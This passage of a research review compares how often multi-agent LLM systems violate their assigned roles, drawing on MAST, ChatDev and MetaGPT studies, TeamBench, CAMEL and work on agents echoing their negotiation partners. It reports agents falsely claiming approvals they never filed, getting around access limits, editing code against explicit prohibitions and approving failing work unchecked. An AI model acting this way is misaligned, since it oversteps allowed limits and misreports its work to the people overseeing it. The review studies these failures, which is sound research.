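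The last of the six, reasoning-action mismatch, is also the largest, with 13.2% of all labels. Its definition doesn't mention other agents, but it arguably belongs in the category because teammates usually see an agent's messages and not its private reasoning, so a mismatch can leave them misinformed. This happened when HyperAgent's Navigator worked out a repair for pylint and sent the Planner only the existing code. But the same label would apply to a lone agent that decides to run one command and runs another, and the 13.2% combines both kinds of mismatch.

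Cemri and colleagues' own rule for what belongs in the taxonomy is stricter than this. In the first version, they explain that they left out some common faults, such as repeated text, because these can occur even when a program calls a single model. Reasoning-action mismatch and task derailment can also occur in such programs. Without these two modes, the category would shrink from about 32% of labels to about 12%. The two modes that need a second agent by definition, withholding information and ignoring input, account for only 2.75% of labels.

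This is a minimum, because many failures to ask for clarification must have involved a teammate, and so must some of the mismatches. Counting only faults that depend on teammates or on assigned roles, the shares are 1.9%, 1.5% (role violations) and 0.85%, so role violations are about a third of the total. They are rare in MAST partly because most of the faults on its list can happen to any agent.

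The correlations between the three categories don't show that the six modes within one category belong together. In the second version, Cemri and colleagues report correlations of 0.17 to 0.32, down from 0.43 to 0.52 in the first, and take the low values as evidence that the categories capture different things. They may be right about that. Evidence for grouping the six modes would be that runs with one of them tend to have the others. Cemri and colleagues also found correlations of up to 0.63 between individual modes with similar symptoms, and note that an automated annotator may confuse such modes.

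AG2's results point the same way. In MathChat, one of the two agents mostly keeps sending the same instruction to continue, so there is little teamwork to go wrong. Yet on grade-school problems these runs averaged 1.33 misalignment labels, more than the 1.21 on olympiad problems and the 1.01 on exam questions. (The text accompanying these numbers states that misalignment was much lower on the grade-school problems. Either the text or the printed value must be wrong.)

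### MAST on an agent without teammates

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, come close to directly testing the misalignment category. They applied MAST to 310 traces from ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations tasks such as finding the cause of an outage. The agent that produced the traces was built with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, ran on three models, and apparently worked alone with its tools. The researchers scored it by recall, the share of the correct answers it found.

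| Model | Traces | Average recall | Failure modes per failed trace | Reasoning-action mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 | 31% |
| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 92% of failures |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 | 94% of traces |

The most common "inter-agent" mode appeared in nearly all the runs of one model and nearly all the failures of another, even though the agent had no teammates. Kimi-K2 would often identify the right next step and then run a redundant or irrelevant command. About a quarter of its failed runs were also labeled as task derailment. After a small tool error, the agent would stop investigating the outage and start debugging its own scripts.

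To fit this agent, Sebin and colleagues describe the misalignment category more broadly than the MAST paper does, as covering how agents talk to each other "or the environment". The category then makes sense for an agent that only uses tools, but its share of failures no longer measures coordination between agents.

A failure mode's share of labels can understate how much its frequency differs between models. If 92% of Kimi-K2's failed runs have a mismatch and the average failed run has 4.7 modes, mismatches make up about 20% of the labels. For Gemini-3-Flash, 31% and 2.6 modes give roughly 12%, treating the 31% as if it applied only to failed runs. Kimi-K2's rate of runs with a mismatch is about three times as high, but its label share is less than twice as high, because a weak model's failed runs also get more labels of other kinds.

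Sebin and colleagues could have used MAST's label for role violations, mode 1.2, but their discussion gives no frequency for it. A high frequency would be hard to interpret here anyway. An agent without teammates can neglect its duties or exceed its limits, but it can't take over another agent's work. Its role is also nearly the same as its task, so an annotator would probably choose mode 1.1, disobeying the task specification. The researchers do report that the agents frequently departed from the required tool format or order of steps, and they classify this as mode 1.1.

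The study has useful data on failures that agents can have whether or not they work in a team. For example, loss of conversation history occurred in 24% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces, 7% of Kimi-K2's and none of Gemini-3-Flash's. The study does not provide a second estimate of how common role violations are.

### Roles in 3,211 failed debates

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much higher count for a label with "role" in its name. The study examined debates among three to seven agents running on open models, from a small Llama to GPT-OSS-120B. In most set-ups, each agent first answered a question independently. The agents then saw one another's answers, confidence scores and explanations, and could revise their own, for at most five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator chose the final answer. The questions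 covered subjects including finance, medicine, ethics and general knowledge. There were also programming tasks, in which the agents wrote and revised code.

Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of these had lasted more than one round. Pitre and colleagues built their taxonomy from those 3,211. The language model GPT-5.4-nano summarised what went wrong in each run and proposed three to eight short tags with evidence. The researchers merged similar tags and sorted them into six broad categories and more specific labels, again largely with language models.

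The specific label "role/access coordination failure", in the coordination and orchestration category, occurs in 393 of the 3,211 runs, a run rate of 12.2%. It accounts for 404 of the 15,087 labels the pipeline assigned, a label share of 2.7%. The same data can therefore support saying that this problem occurs in about one failed run in eight or that it makes up fewer than 3% of failures.

On either measure, the label is more common than mode 1.2 in MAST, but it covers something different. Pitre and colleagues define it as missing information or poor coordination that results from "assigned roles, permissions, context access, or division of labor", so an agent can follow its role exactly and still be part of such a failure. In the role-based debates, some agents could consult supporting documents, while the others had to rely on their role and what had come up in the debate. If an agent without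 the documents accepts a wrong answer for lack of evidence, the division of labour may be at fault even though no agent has broken its role specification.

For this reason, the 12.2% could be too high as a count of role violations. It could also be too low. Many of the debates gave the agents no distinct roles, so they had little opportunity to break one. Some conduct that MAST would count under mode 1.2 also has other labels here. In some runs, a supervisor was supposed to review answers, ask follow-up questions and guide the agents. Pitre and colleagues have a separate label for a moderator or supervisor that asks the wrong questions or fails to insist on checks, and it occurs in 348 runs, or 10.8%. A supervisor that leaves out questions it was told to ask has violated its role in MAST's sense. Another 186 runs contain an agent that contributed little or nothing.

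The count for a fault can therefore depend heavily on how finely a taxonomy divides similar faults. The clearest example in this study is sycophancy, where an agent defers to others without judging for itself. Only one of the 3,211 runs has this label, but 1,053 have the label "social convergence without verification", which includes agents that agree because others agree. Another annotator could easily label many of those runs as sycophancy.

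Role-related faults were far from the most common. In 62.1% of runs, agents kept to a wrong interpretation after someone had offered a correction, and in 59.6% they agreed too early. Among the broader categories, 94.9% of runs included a failure to recover from an error, and 83.4% included a faulty group decision. These rates are high partly because the prompt given to GPT-5.4-nano stated that the run had failed and requested several labels. The final average was 4.7 labels per run.

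On average, the automatic labels agree fairly well with human judgement. Three annotators labelled each of 200 randomly chosen failed runs, and the researchers settled the differences. Compared with these settled labels, the automatic labels had an F1 score of 0.84 at the specific level. (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.) As with MAST, an average over all labels doesn't show how accurate the role label is.

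Pitre and colleagues also compared set-ups that differed in only one respect, using the same questions. Giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on how often they failed. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several sources, one three-agent team was right 39% of the time when it had only the question and 71% with assigned roles. This improvement probably came from the supporting text that one role could access, rather than from the roles themselves, because access to evidence had the largest effect of anything they varied.

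### When agents work for different people

Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues also published a taxonomy in October 2026, in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, but for agents that represent different people or organisations. For example, a buyer's agent might negotiate with a seller's, or a lawyer's agent might need a document that another firm's agent holds. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios. Each agent had its own documents, tools and credentials in a separate container, and could reach the others only by sending messages. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

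Their taxonomy has 20 failure modes and no general label for role violations. The closest is "scope distortion", which they list under discovery and delegation. It applies when an agent passes on part of a task and a constraint gets lost or changes. For instance, a price ceiling or required approval may disappear, and the second agent then does something its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) never authorised. The second agent may have followed its instructions, so the fault can lie with the agent that delegated the work.

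Other role breaches fall under several modes in the conduct category. In one contract negotiation, a specialist agent reported that it had approved and filed the terms, but the lead agent found no approval record. Shekkizhar and colleagues count this as claiming an action that never happened. Separate modes cover acting on an expired approval and getting around the limits of the environment. In some scenarios, only one agent was supposed to have web access. Agents without access sometimes found another route, and a few teams that lacked the necessary access passed the test this way. This resembles role overstepping, but the researchers classify it as probing the environment.

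A software release also shows that whether an action violates a role depends on the authority written into the agents' instructions. A security agent marked a malicious package with "BLOCK", and the release engineer's agent shipped the code anyway. This did not necessarily violate the security agent's role because, as Shekkizhar and colleagues point out, a message from a peer had no power to stop anything in these systems. If the release engineer's instructions gave it the final decision, it made a terrible choice within its role. Shekkizhar and colleagues classify the case as an agent following private instructions against the evidence.

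Shekkizhar and colleagues describe cases of agents violating their roles but give no rate to compare with MAST's 1.5%. They limit their claims to which failures occur, not how often. Automated tools did much of the tagging, and although people checked the most important tags, Shekkizhar and colleagues acknowledge that the process may have missed failures. They do report some patterns that held throughout the collection; for example, no agent ever went back to a source to check another agent's factual claims.

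## Why do some studies find role violations in almost half of all runs?

MAST itself contains a set of runs in which role violations are that common. Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7B, with 100 programming tasks for each combination. (32B and 7B are the models' sizes in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.) The table gives o1's counts.

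| System and model | Runs with mode 1.2 | Labels of all kinds | Label share of mode 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4 of 100 | 293 | 1.4% |
| MetaGPT, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1 of 100 | 213 | 0.5% |
| ChatDev, CodeLlama-7B | 45 of 100 | 801 | 5.6% |
| MetaGPT, CodeLlama-7B | 12 of 100 | 580 | 2.1% |

o1 assigned 801 labels to 100 runs of ChatDev with CodeLlama, or about eight per run. Only 45 of those labels, or 5.6%, were role violations. But a run can receive each label only once, so the 45 labels belong to 45 different runs, which is 45% of all runs.

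Nine of the other 13 failure modes were more common than role violations in these runs. Step repetition and unawareness of termination conditions each occurred in 97 runs, and in about half of the runs the agents restarted the conversation or lost its history. CodeLlama could barely sustain the conversation, and an agent in that state will break its role and fail in other ways too. The low counts, the four runs and the one run on Qwen, are so small that o1's false alarms could account for them.

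The label shares suggest that role violations occur in 4% or 5% of MAST's 1,642 runs, or 66 to 82 runs. If so, the 45 runs from ChatDev with CodeLlama make up more than half of them, and the four combinations in the table account for 62. That leaves at most about 20 among the 1,242 runs on GPT-4o, Claude and other closed models, or less than 2%.

Another of Cemri and colleagues' tables fits this estimate. It shows how often each failure mode occurred in successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, and the figure for mode 1.2, role violation, is always zero. The percentages fit 30 runs of each system, apparently the runs that used GPT-4o. So o1 marked no role violations in any of these ChatDev runs, although the standard example of the mode, the CPO that ended a discussion too early, comes from ChatDev.

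### Comparing an agent's messages with its role text

Two studies from 2026 measured role violations directly, and both found them in a large share of ChatDev runs. The earlier one, *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, uses two measures. The overstepping rate is the share of test cases in which an agent crosses its role boundary at least once in ten turns. Role clarity measures how closely each agent's messages resemble its own role text and the other agents' role texts.

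To calculate role clarity, Zhou and colleagues have a language model convert each role text, and everything each agent wrote, into vectors (long lists of numbers that represent meaning). They then take the cosine similarity between agent i's messages bᵢ and role text rⱼ, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way:

sᵢⱼ = cos(bᵢ, rⱼ)

A softmax turns each agent's row of similarities into positive shares that add up to 1:

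pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / τ)

The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly a small difference in similarity affects the shares. If every agent matched its own role text perfectly and no other, the shares would form the identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The role clarity matrix is the difference from that ideal, M = P − I. Its size ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the role clarity score is 1 / (1 + ‖M‖), which equals 1 for a perfect match.

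Take a made-up case with a CEO and a CPO, and let τ be 0.1.

| | Similarity to CEO text | Similarity to CPO text | Shares | Row of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO's messages | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.73, 0.27 | −0.27, 0.27 |
| CPO's messages | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.05, −0.05 |

The CPO's messages stay close to its own role text, while the CEO's messages resemble the CPO's role text almost as much as the CEO's. The size of M is about 0.39, so the score is 1 / 1.39 = 0.72. With τ = 1, the same similarities would give 0.53, so scores are comparable only when they use the same τ.

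On SWE-Dev, a set of tasks that ask for a new feature in an existing codebase, ChatDev's average score was 0.533 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.501 with Llama-3.1-8B. For a pair of agents, a score of 0.5 means that both agents' messages resemble both role texts equally. The study concentrates on the CEO and the CPO, and if the matrix covers only those two, the measure barely distinguished them. That isn't necessarily evidence of misconduct, because the two agents are discussing the same product and their messages should have much in common. Similarity of meaning also doesn't show which agent had the authority to decide.

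The score also does not track how often agents overstep. On a second set of tasks, the overstepping rate rose from 46.4% to 81.3% for Qwen and from 43.4% to 62.3% for Llama, yet both scores changed by no more than 0.005. When the researchers fine-tuned the models without the role clarity term, the rate fell steeply and the score again barely changed.

### How much depends on the end marker

The rates of 46.4% and 43.4% come from 500 SWE-Dev test cases, half of them easy and half hard. The higher ones come from SRDD, a collection of 1,200 short software descriptions. It is odd that the rates are higher there, because ChatDev's developers introduced SRDD themselves, and choosing a product's form makes more sense for a new program than for a feature in an old one. (Qwen's rates of 43.0% on the easy cases and 49.7% on the hard ones can't come from a single pass, since one case in 250 is worth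 0.4 points. They may be averages over several passes.)

It is harder to establish what counts as crossing a boundary. Zhou and colleagues treat ChatDev's end marker as the sign that a conversation was free of overstepping, and they used it to select good conversations for training. They also report every SWE-Dev rate under two rules. The strict rule requires the word INFO in angle brackets. The relaxed rule also accepts the bare word, which has the wrong format but still conveys the intended decision.

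Qwen's rate rises from 46.4% to 67.0% under the relaxed rule. It should fall if cases counted as overstepping because the agents never closed the chat properly. The detector may instead count the marker as evidence of overstepping, for instance when an agent closes the chat before its partner has agreed, which would resemble MAST's example of the CPO. A relaxed rule would then catch more closings. Alternatively, the second figure may add badly formatted decisions to the violations, in which case many of the violations are little more than typing errors.

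On either reading, a pair of angle brackets changes about a fifth of Qwen's cases from compliant to overstepping. Llama's overstepping rate rises by only 1.2 points, from 43.4% to 44.6%. Depending on the rule, Qwen therefore oversteps either slightly more often than Llama or about 50% more often.

Trouble with ending a chat does not have to count as a role violation, because MAST has separate modes for ending too early and for not knowing when to stop. Of the 100 ChatDev runs on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, o1 labeled 94 as having agents unaware of the termination conditions and four as having agents that broke their roles. A detector that relied on the end marker could therefore report a very high rate of overstepping for a system where o1 would report almost none.

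### The same system with GPT-4o as judge

Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by having GPT-4o judge what each agent did and ignore formatting. They used all 1,200 SRDD tasks. In ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B, at least one agent overstepped its role in 512 tasks (42.67%), which contained 987 overstepping trajectories. In MetaGPT with Llama-3.1-8B, this happened in 304 tasks (25.33%), which contained 423 such trajectories.

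False alarms by GPT-4o probably explain little of the high rate. Yang and colleagues took a sample of 100 ChatDev trajectories, half of which GPT-4o had labelled "overstepping", and labelled them by hand without seeing its verdicts. Their labels matched GPT-4o's on 100% of the CEO's trajectories, 98% of the CPO's and 96% of the reviewer's. Because they followed the criteria they had given GPT-4o, this agreement supports only the claim that GPT-4o applied their definition correctly. Someone who thinks ChatDev's reviewer may fix bugs, as its role text allows, would still dispute some of the labels.

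The rates for individual roles come from a separate run of 2,000 SWE-Dev tasks, with Qwen2.5-7B in both systems.

| System | Roles that often overstepped | Highest rate among the others |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | CEO 35.7%, CPO 31.9%, reviewer 18.5% | programmer 1.4% |
| MetaGPT | product manager 19.2%, project manager 15.7% | quality assurance engineer 2.1% |

In MetaGPT, much as in ChatDev, managers overstep their roles far more often than the agents that write the code. A system's overall rate of role violations therefore depends heavily on how many managers it has and how much they talk.

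Smaller models overstepped their roles more often. In ChatDev, the rate was 55.9% for what Yang and colleagues call the 2.5B version of Qwen2.5, 42.67% for the 7B version, and 35.8% for the 14B version. (No Qwen2.5 model has 2.5 billion parameters, so they probably mean the version with 1.5 or 3 billion.) The trend is clear but not very steep, since doubling the size from 7 to 14 billion parameters lowered the rate by about seven points.

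Yang and colleagues also report a "role clarity score", 0.621 for ChatDev with Qwen, but they calculate it as the plain cosine similarity between an agent's messages and its own role text, without comparing the messages with other roles. Their score therefore measures something different from the 0.528 that Zhou and colleagues report for the same system, model and tasks.

### What explains the gap

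The main results now range from 4% to 81% for a single system.

| Study | Model in ChatDev | Tasks | How the researchers detected violations | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | ProgramDev-v2 | o1, choosing among 14 modes | 4% |
| Cemri and colleagues | CodeLlama-7B | ProgramDev-v2 | o1, choosing among 14 modes | 45% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | SRDD | GPT-4o, asked only about overstepping | 42.7% |
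| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | SWE-Dev | Apparently the end marker | 46.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | SRDD | Apparently the end marker | 81.3% |

The increase from MAST's 1.5% of labels to 4% or 5% of runs is due to the change in unit. The higher rates in the table all count runs or tasks, which still makes violations look frequent because a single violation is enough to count the whole run. If an agent had a 5% chance of overstepping its role in each turn, independently of the other turns, a ten-turn chat would contain at least one violation about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A rate near one half can therefore occur even when agents keep to their roles in almost every message.

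The method of detection seems to matter more than the definition. Mode 1.2 is broader than overstepping, so going by the definitions alone, o1 should have flagged more runs than GPT-4o, but it flagged fewer. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o one agent's trajectory at a time, with the role texts and a single question. For MAST, o1 had to look for 14 kinds of fault in a whole trace, and the traces that people read by hand averaged over 15,000 lines. A reviewer's comment that ends with a rewritten program is easy to miss in a log that long, particularly if the run also failed for a more obvious reason.

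Zhou and colleagues' rate for Qwen2.5-7B on SRDD is almost twice as high as Yang and colleagues' rate for the same system, model and tasks, even though Zhou and colleagues concentrate on two roles and Yang and colleagues count three. The set-ups can't have been identical, since 97% of the programs ran in one study and 87% in the other. But the settings would have to differ greatly to double the rate, so the treatment of the end marker again seems the likelier cause.

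Model strength clearly matters within each study, but it doesn't explain the gap between studies. In MAST, ChatDev's rate of role violations was 45% with CodeLlama and 4% with the larger, newer model. If the rate in Yang and colleagues' study kept falling with model size as it did between 7 and 14 billion parameters, they would find overstepping in a little under 30% of tasks with a 32B model, whereas o1 found role violations in 4% of MAST's ChatDev runs with the larger model. That gap is large, though the comparison is rough because MAST used different tasks and a version of Qwen trained for code.

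A newer model does not always do better, either. Cemri and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in MetaGPT. GPT-4o had 39% fewer system design failures and also fewer inter-agent misalignment failures, while both models had many verification failures. These are totals for whole categories, and role violations are a tiny part of system design. In ChatDev with Qwen, for instance, they were four of the 230 system design labels. The comparison therefore gives almost no evidence about which model keeps to its role.

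The same limitation applies to most of MAST's evidence on frameworks. On GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in system design and inter-agent misalignment, but 1.56 times as many in verification. Cemri and colleagues attribute the first difference to MetaGPT's written operating procedures and the second to ChatDev's separate reviewing and testing phases. The only counts for roles specifically come from the open models, where ChatDev had about four times as many affected runs as MetaGPT. That difference is too large to be chance with CodeLlama (45 runs against 12), but could easily be chance with Qwen (four against one).

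Yang and colleagues' rates by role also suggest that MetaGPT has a lower violation rate than ChatDev when both systems run on Qwen. MetaGPT's rate is at most 38.5%, which it would reach only if no two of its agents overstepped in the same task. ChatDev's is at least 35.7%, the rate for its CEO alone, and is probably well above that. But the two studies may not have used the same MetaGPT team. Cemri and colleagues describe MetaGPT as having agents such as a coder and a verifier, and the trace they print comes from a role called SimpleCoder. If their other MetaGPT runs used that simpler team, those runs lacked the product manager and project manager, which did nearly all of MetaGPT's overstepping in Yang and colleagues' study.

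The framework can't be the main explanation for the gap, though, because ChatDev produced both the lowest and the highest rate in the table. The best-supported explanation is that high rates come from combining detectors that look specifically for overstepping with models small enough to overstep often. A direct test would be to label the same traces twice, once using o1 with MAST's instructions and once using GPT-4o with Yang and colleagues' prompt.

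### Models of 2026

The high rates for ChatDev come from small open models released in 2023 and 2024. The closest evidence for newer commercial models comes from *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which uses teams with a Planner that reads the full requirements, an Executor that changes the files and a Verifier that approves or rejects the result. In one experiment, the researchers assigned these roles by prompt alone and gave 25 tasks to models from three families, including Google's Gemini-3 Flash, for 150 runs in total. The Verifier's instructions stated that it could not modify the workspace.

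The Verifiers tried to edit the Executor's code 256 times, an average of 1.7 times per run. ChatDev's reviewer overstepped in the same way, but the Verifiers' prohibition was much more explicit. Capable models evidently still take over another agent's work when the only restriction is in the prompt.

Kim and colleagues used fixed rules to detect violations and counted them by turn. In the average run, 6.4% of turns contained a violation. This figure can't be compared directly with those for ChatDev, which are shares of runs. If violations were spread at random, a run of 20 turns would have a 73% chance of containing at least one, and teams in a related TeamBench experiment averaged between 20 and 55 turns, depending on the models. Violations probably come in clusters, which would lower the share of affected runs, but that share could still be as high as the ChatDev figures.

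The choice of rules also affects how many violations a study finds. Kim and colleagues also recorded 261 cases of an Executor making plans, but it is debatable whether an agent that works out its own next steps has taken over the Planner's job. On the other hand, when they tried mixed teams of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the Verifiers that gave a verdict approved 49.4% of the submissions that failed an automatic test. Some approved the work without looking at the Executor's evidence. Such approvals neglect the Verifier's central duty and so are role violations in the broad sense, but Kim and colleagues match them to MAST's mode 3.2, incomplete verification, instead of mode 1.2.

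Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, looked at neglect in more recent models, among them Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They tested eight models as senior agents that must turn other people's material into a decision or report. The senior agents could only read files, and the researchers had written the material in advance, so overstepping of the ChatDev kind was impossible. There were three situations:

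- A judge rules on a case in which one side's lawyer has misstated a fact that the judge can check. The false fact ended up in 2.9% of rulings.
- A committee chair reports claims from witnesses who attached two limitations to each. Depending on the model, the chair left out both limitations in 20% to 65% of the claims it cited.
- Two conference chairs, one advising the other, decide on a research paper. Three vague reviews oppose the decision that the real conference made, and one detailed review supports it. The final decision went with the vague majority in 20% of cases for Claude Opus 5 and 71% for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model.

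These percentages are as high as some of the overstepping rates, but they don't measure how often agents disobeyed instructions. In the basic version of the experiment, the prompt contained only the role's title and the task. The duty to weigh the reviews comes from the real institution's public rules and was not in the agent's role specification.

Siding with the majority also doesn't prove neglect, since a chair might read the paper and reach the same conclusion. To account for this, Xie and colleagues measured how often each model disagreed with the real decision when it saw only the paper. Across all eight models, chairs sided with the vague majority 17 percentage points more often than they disagreed with the real decision from the paper alone. The excess was 47 points for GLM-5.3 and zero for Claude Opus 5. The reviews still affected Claude, which on 22 of the 118 papers agreed with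 the real decision when a detailed majority supported it but not when a vague majority opposed it. No paper showed the reverse. Adding the duties to the prompt eliminated the excess for the eight models taken together.

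## Do agents lose their roles as a conversation grows longer?

ChatDev's reviewer overstepped its role within a single reply, so a role violation doesn't require a long conversation. Agents might also start out in their roles and lose them later. Most of the evidence on this comes from conversations between two agents.

### Role flipping in CAMEL

In *CAMEL* (2023), Li, Hammoud and colleagues had pairs of GPT-3.5 agents work on tasks together. One agent played a user who gives instructions, such as a stock trader who wants a trading bot. The other played an assistant who carries them out, such as a Python programmer. The researchers combined 50 user roles with 50 assistant roles and used ten tasks for each combination, which produced 25,000 conversations. In some, the assistant began to give instructions and the user followed them, which the paper calls role flipping.

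The researchers had already seen role flipping in early tests and wrote the prompts to prevent it. Both prompts contained the line "Never flip roles!", and the assistant's prompt also said "Never instruct me!" The assistant had to start each answer with "Solution" and end it by asking for the next request. The user had to give instructions and not ask questions. Role flipping still appeared in the finished collection of conversations.

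In one example, the user and assistant agents ended up swapping roles. The user asked for access to a folder of translated documents. The assistant replied in the user's format, with an instruction and an input, and asked for the first document to review. The user then apologised that, as an AI language model, it could not see the documents, and offered suggestions on grammar and punctuation.

The count of role flips comes from a rule that ended a conversation when the assistant gave an instruction. This was the most common reason the 25,000 conversations ended. The rule may also have caught other faults, because assistants sometimes repeated the user's instruction word for word. It also ended conversations at the first flip, so nobody can tell whether the agents would have recovered.

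The required answer format may have contributed to the problem by making the assistant end every message with a request to its partner. When the researchers removed the format, fewer conversations ended in a flip and more ended with the task done. However, the assistants also made more empty promises.

### Customers that talk like the hotel

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, studied a similar reversal between agents that represent different parties, about a year before Shekkizhar's work on teams across organisations. In their hotel scenario, a customer agent looks for a good room within a budget and a hotel agent tries to maximise revenue. The other scenarios were car sales, industrial purchasing and a medical consultation. Each agent had private instructions, tools and a scoring rule for the outcome, and saw only the messages its partner sent. The researchers paired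 22 versions of the customer agent with three of the seller, which makes 66 configurations, and collected more than 2,500 conversations. (Some of the 22 versions differ only in how much the model reasons before it answers.)

In one hotel conversation, the customer agent ran on Gemini-2.5-Pro and the hotel agent on GPT-5. The hotel agent offered a king room with Wi-Fi, breakfast and late checkout for $145, or $140 if the customer confirmed immediately. The customer agent took the $140 offer and gave the name John Smith, and the hotel agent confirmed the booking. Both agents had kept to their roles until then, but the customer agent now replied as if it were the hotel. It sent the confirmation back, beginning "You are all set, Mr. Smith!", then said the hotel looked forward to welcoming him and asked whether it could help with anything else.

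This is clearly echoing, but it came after the booking and probably did no harm. In a car sale, echoing seems to have helped the buyer. The dealer wanted $35,500 for a car and another $500 for a backup camera. The customer agent, talking like a salesperson, offered to include the camera for a total of $35,000, and the dealer agreed. In a much worse case, a supplier had no details on some battery cells, and the purchasing agent wrote a formal proposal to sell 100,000 of them for $320,000. A count of echoing includes all three cases.

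### How often it happened

Shekkizhar and colleagues detected echoing by giving GPT-4o each completed conversation and a description of both roles. GPT-4o judged whether an agent had adopted its partner's language, perspective or aims, and if so, identified the agent and the first message where it happened. About 93% of all runs ended in a completed deal, so the usual measure of success, deal completion, would not have revealed the problem.

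The researchers report that people checked 150 conversations, half of them flagged by GPT-4o where possible, and agreed with GPT-4o 91.1% of the time (κ = 0.82). But these figures exactly fit a sample of 90 conversations, 30 from each type of sale. If the sample was 90, people confirmed 39 of the 45 conversations that GPT-4o had flagged and found two more cases among the 45 it had cleared. If these error rates hold for every model, a reported rate of 70% corresponds to a true rate of about 62%, and a reported 5% to about 9%.

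The choice of judge matters more. On a separate sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28.0% of conversations, Claude Haiku in 40.9% and GPT-4.1 in 46.2%. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that their rates may therefore be too low. In their human check, however, people found few cases that GPT-4o had missed, which is evidence against this.

Rates for individual models ranged from about 5% to 70% in the three types of sale. The table shows four of the customer models.

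| Customer model | Conversations with echoing, by type of sale | Average turn of first echo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64–73% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 58% car sales, 25% hotel, 17% purchasing | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | about 3 or 4 |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | about 3 or 4 |

Small models did not do worse here. Llama-3.1-8B echoed in 11.5% of conversations, although it often overstepped its role in ChatDev. Reasoning also made little difference. Models that reason before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, with nearly the same rate at low, medium and high effort. Models that answered without reasoning echoed in 37.7%, but that group contains a different mix of models.

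In the medical consultation, most models did not echo. The exceptions were GPT-5 at 2%, the Gemini models at 15–18% and Llama-3.1-8B at 30%, well above its rate in sales. One agent playing the patient began to interpret its own blood sugar readings as a doctor would. Shekkizhar and colleagues think that a doctor's clear authority helps keep the roles separate, but they note that echoing is harder to recognise when two agents are supposed to share knowledge.

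### Length or stage?

The first echo came at turn 7.6 on average, with a median of 8. Conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, and those without it lasted 8.7. If the risk were the same at every turn, the average first echo in a conversation of 9.6 turns would come at about turn 5. The risk therefore seems to rise as the conversation goes on.

That doesn't show that length is the cause. The typical echo came about two turns before the end, when a sale is closing. At that point a seller confirms the order, thanks the customer and offers further help, so a customer agent that copies its partner will sound like a seller. To test whether the cause is length or closing the sale, researchers could have the agents bargain for much longer before closing, or close after three turns.

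Other work offers some evidence that agents lose their roles as conversations grow longer. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) also cites it, along with later experiments in which models followed instructions less well as conversations grew. The proposed cause is attention decay, in which the original instructions have less influence on what the model writes next as the conversation fills with other text.

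Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, measured drift during the conversation. Their client agents had invented personalities and sought help from a responder agent. Before the conversation and at intervals during it, the researchers asked the client about its values, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. They put these questions in separate calls to the model, so the conversation itself did not change. They then converted the answers to vectors and calculated

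drift at turn t = 1 − cos(first answer, answer at turn t),

which is zero if the meaning has not changed. The answers moved gradually away from the first ones. This is better evidence of drift than a late echo, because it compares the same agent with itself at several points.

Luo and Laban also found that length alone doesn't produce echoing. They compared two ways of labelling messages, keeping the personalities, models and 20-message limit the same. In one condition, the client received an ordinary transcript whose fixed speaker labels did not necessarily match its own point of view. In the other, each agent saw its own messages marked as SELF and the other agent's as PARTNER. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the ordinary transcript, depending on the models, and in none with the new labels, though an automated judge had flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled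 conversations. The new labels also reduced drift in the client's answers, but did not eliminate it.

Confusing transcripts can't fully explain what happened in the hotel and car sales, though, because each agent kept its own version of the conversation, with its own messages labelled as the assistant's. Its partner's messages presumably had the user label, and developers train models to serve whoever has that label. Shekkizhar and colleagues similarly suggest that customer agents echo more than sellers because training favours service roles.

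In CAMEL, however, the assistant took over the user agent's job of giving instructions, which a tendency to be helpful does not explain. In both studies the agent copied the other agent's recent messages, so imitation may be the more general cause.

### Telling the agent who it is

Shekkizhar and colleagues tried three versions of the role prompt. The first told the agent that it was a customer booking a room. The second also described a person who needs a room and wants the best value. The third added that the agent represented only the customer's interests and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. Gemini-2.5-Flash stayed between 64% and 73% with all three, and the results for OpenAI's models were mixed.

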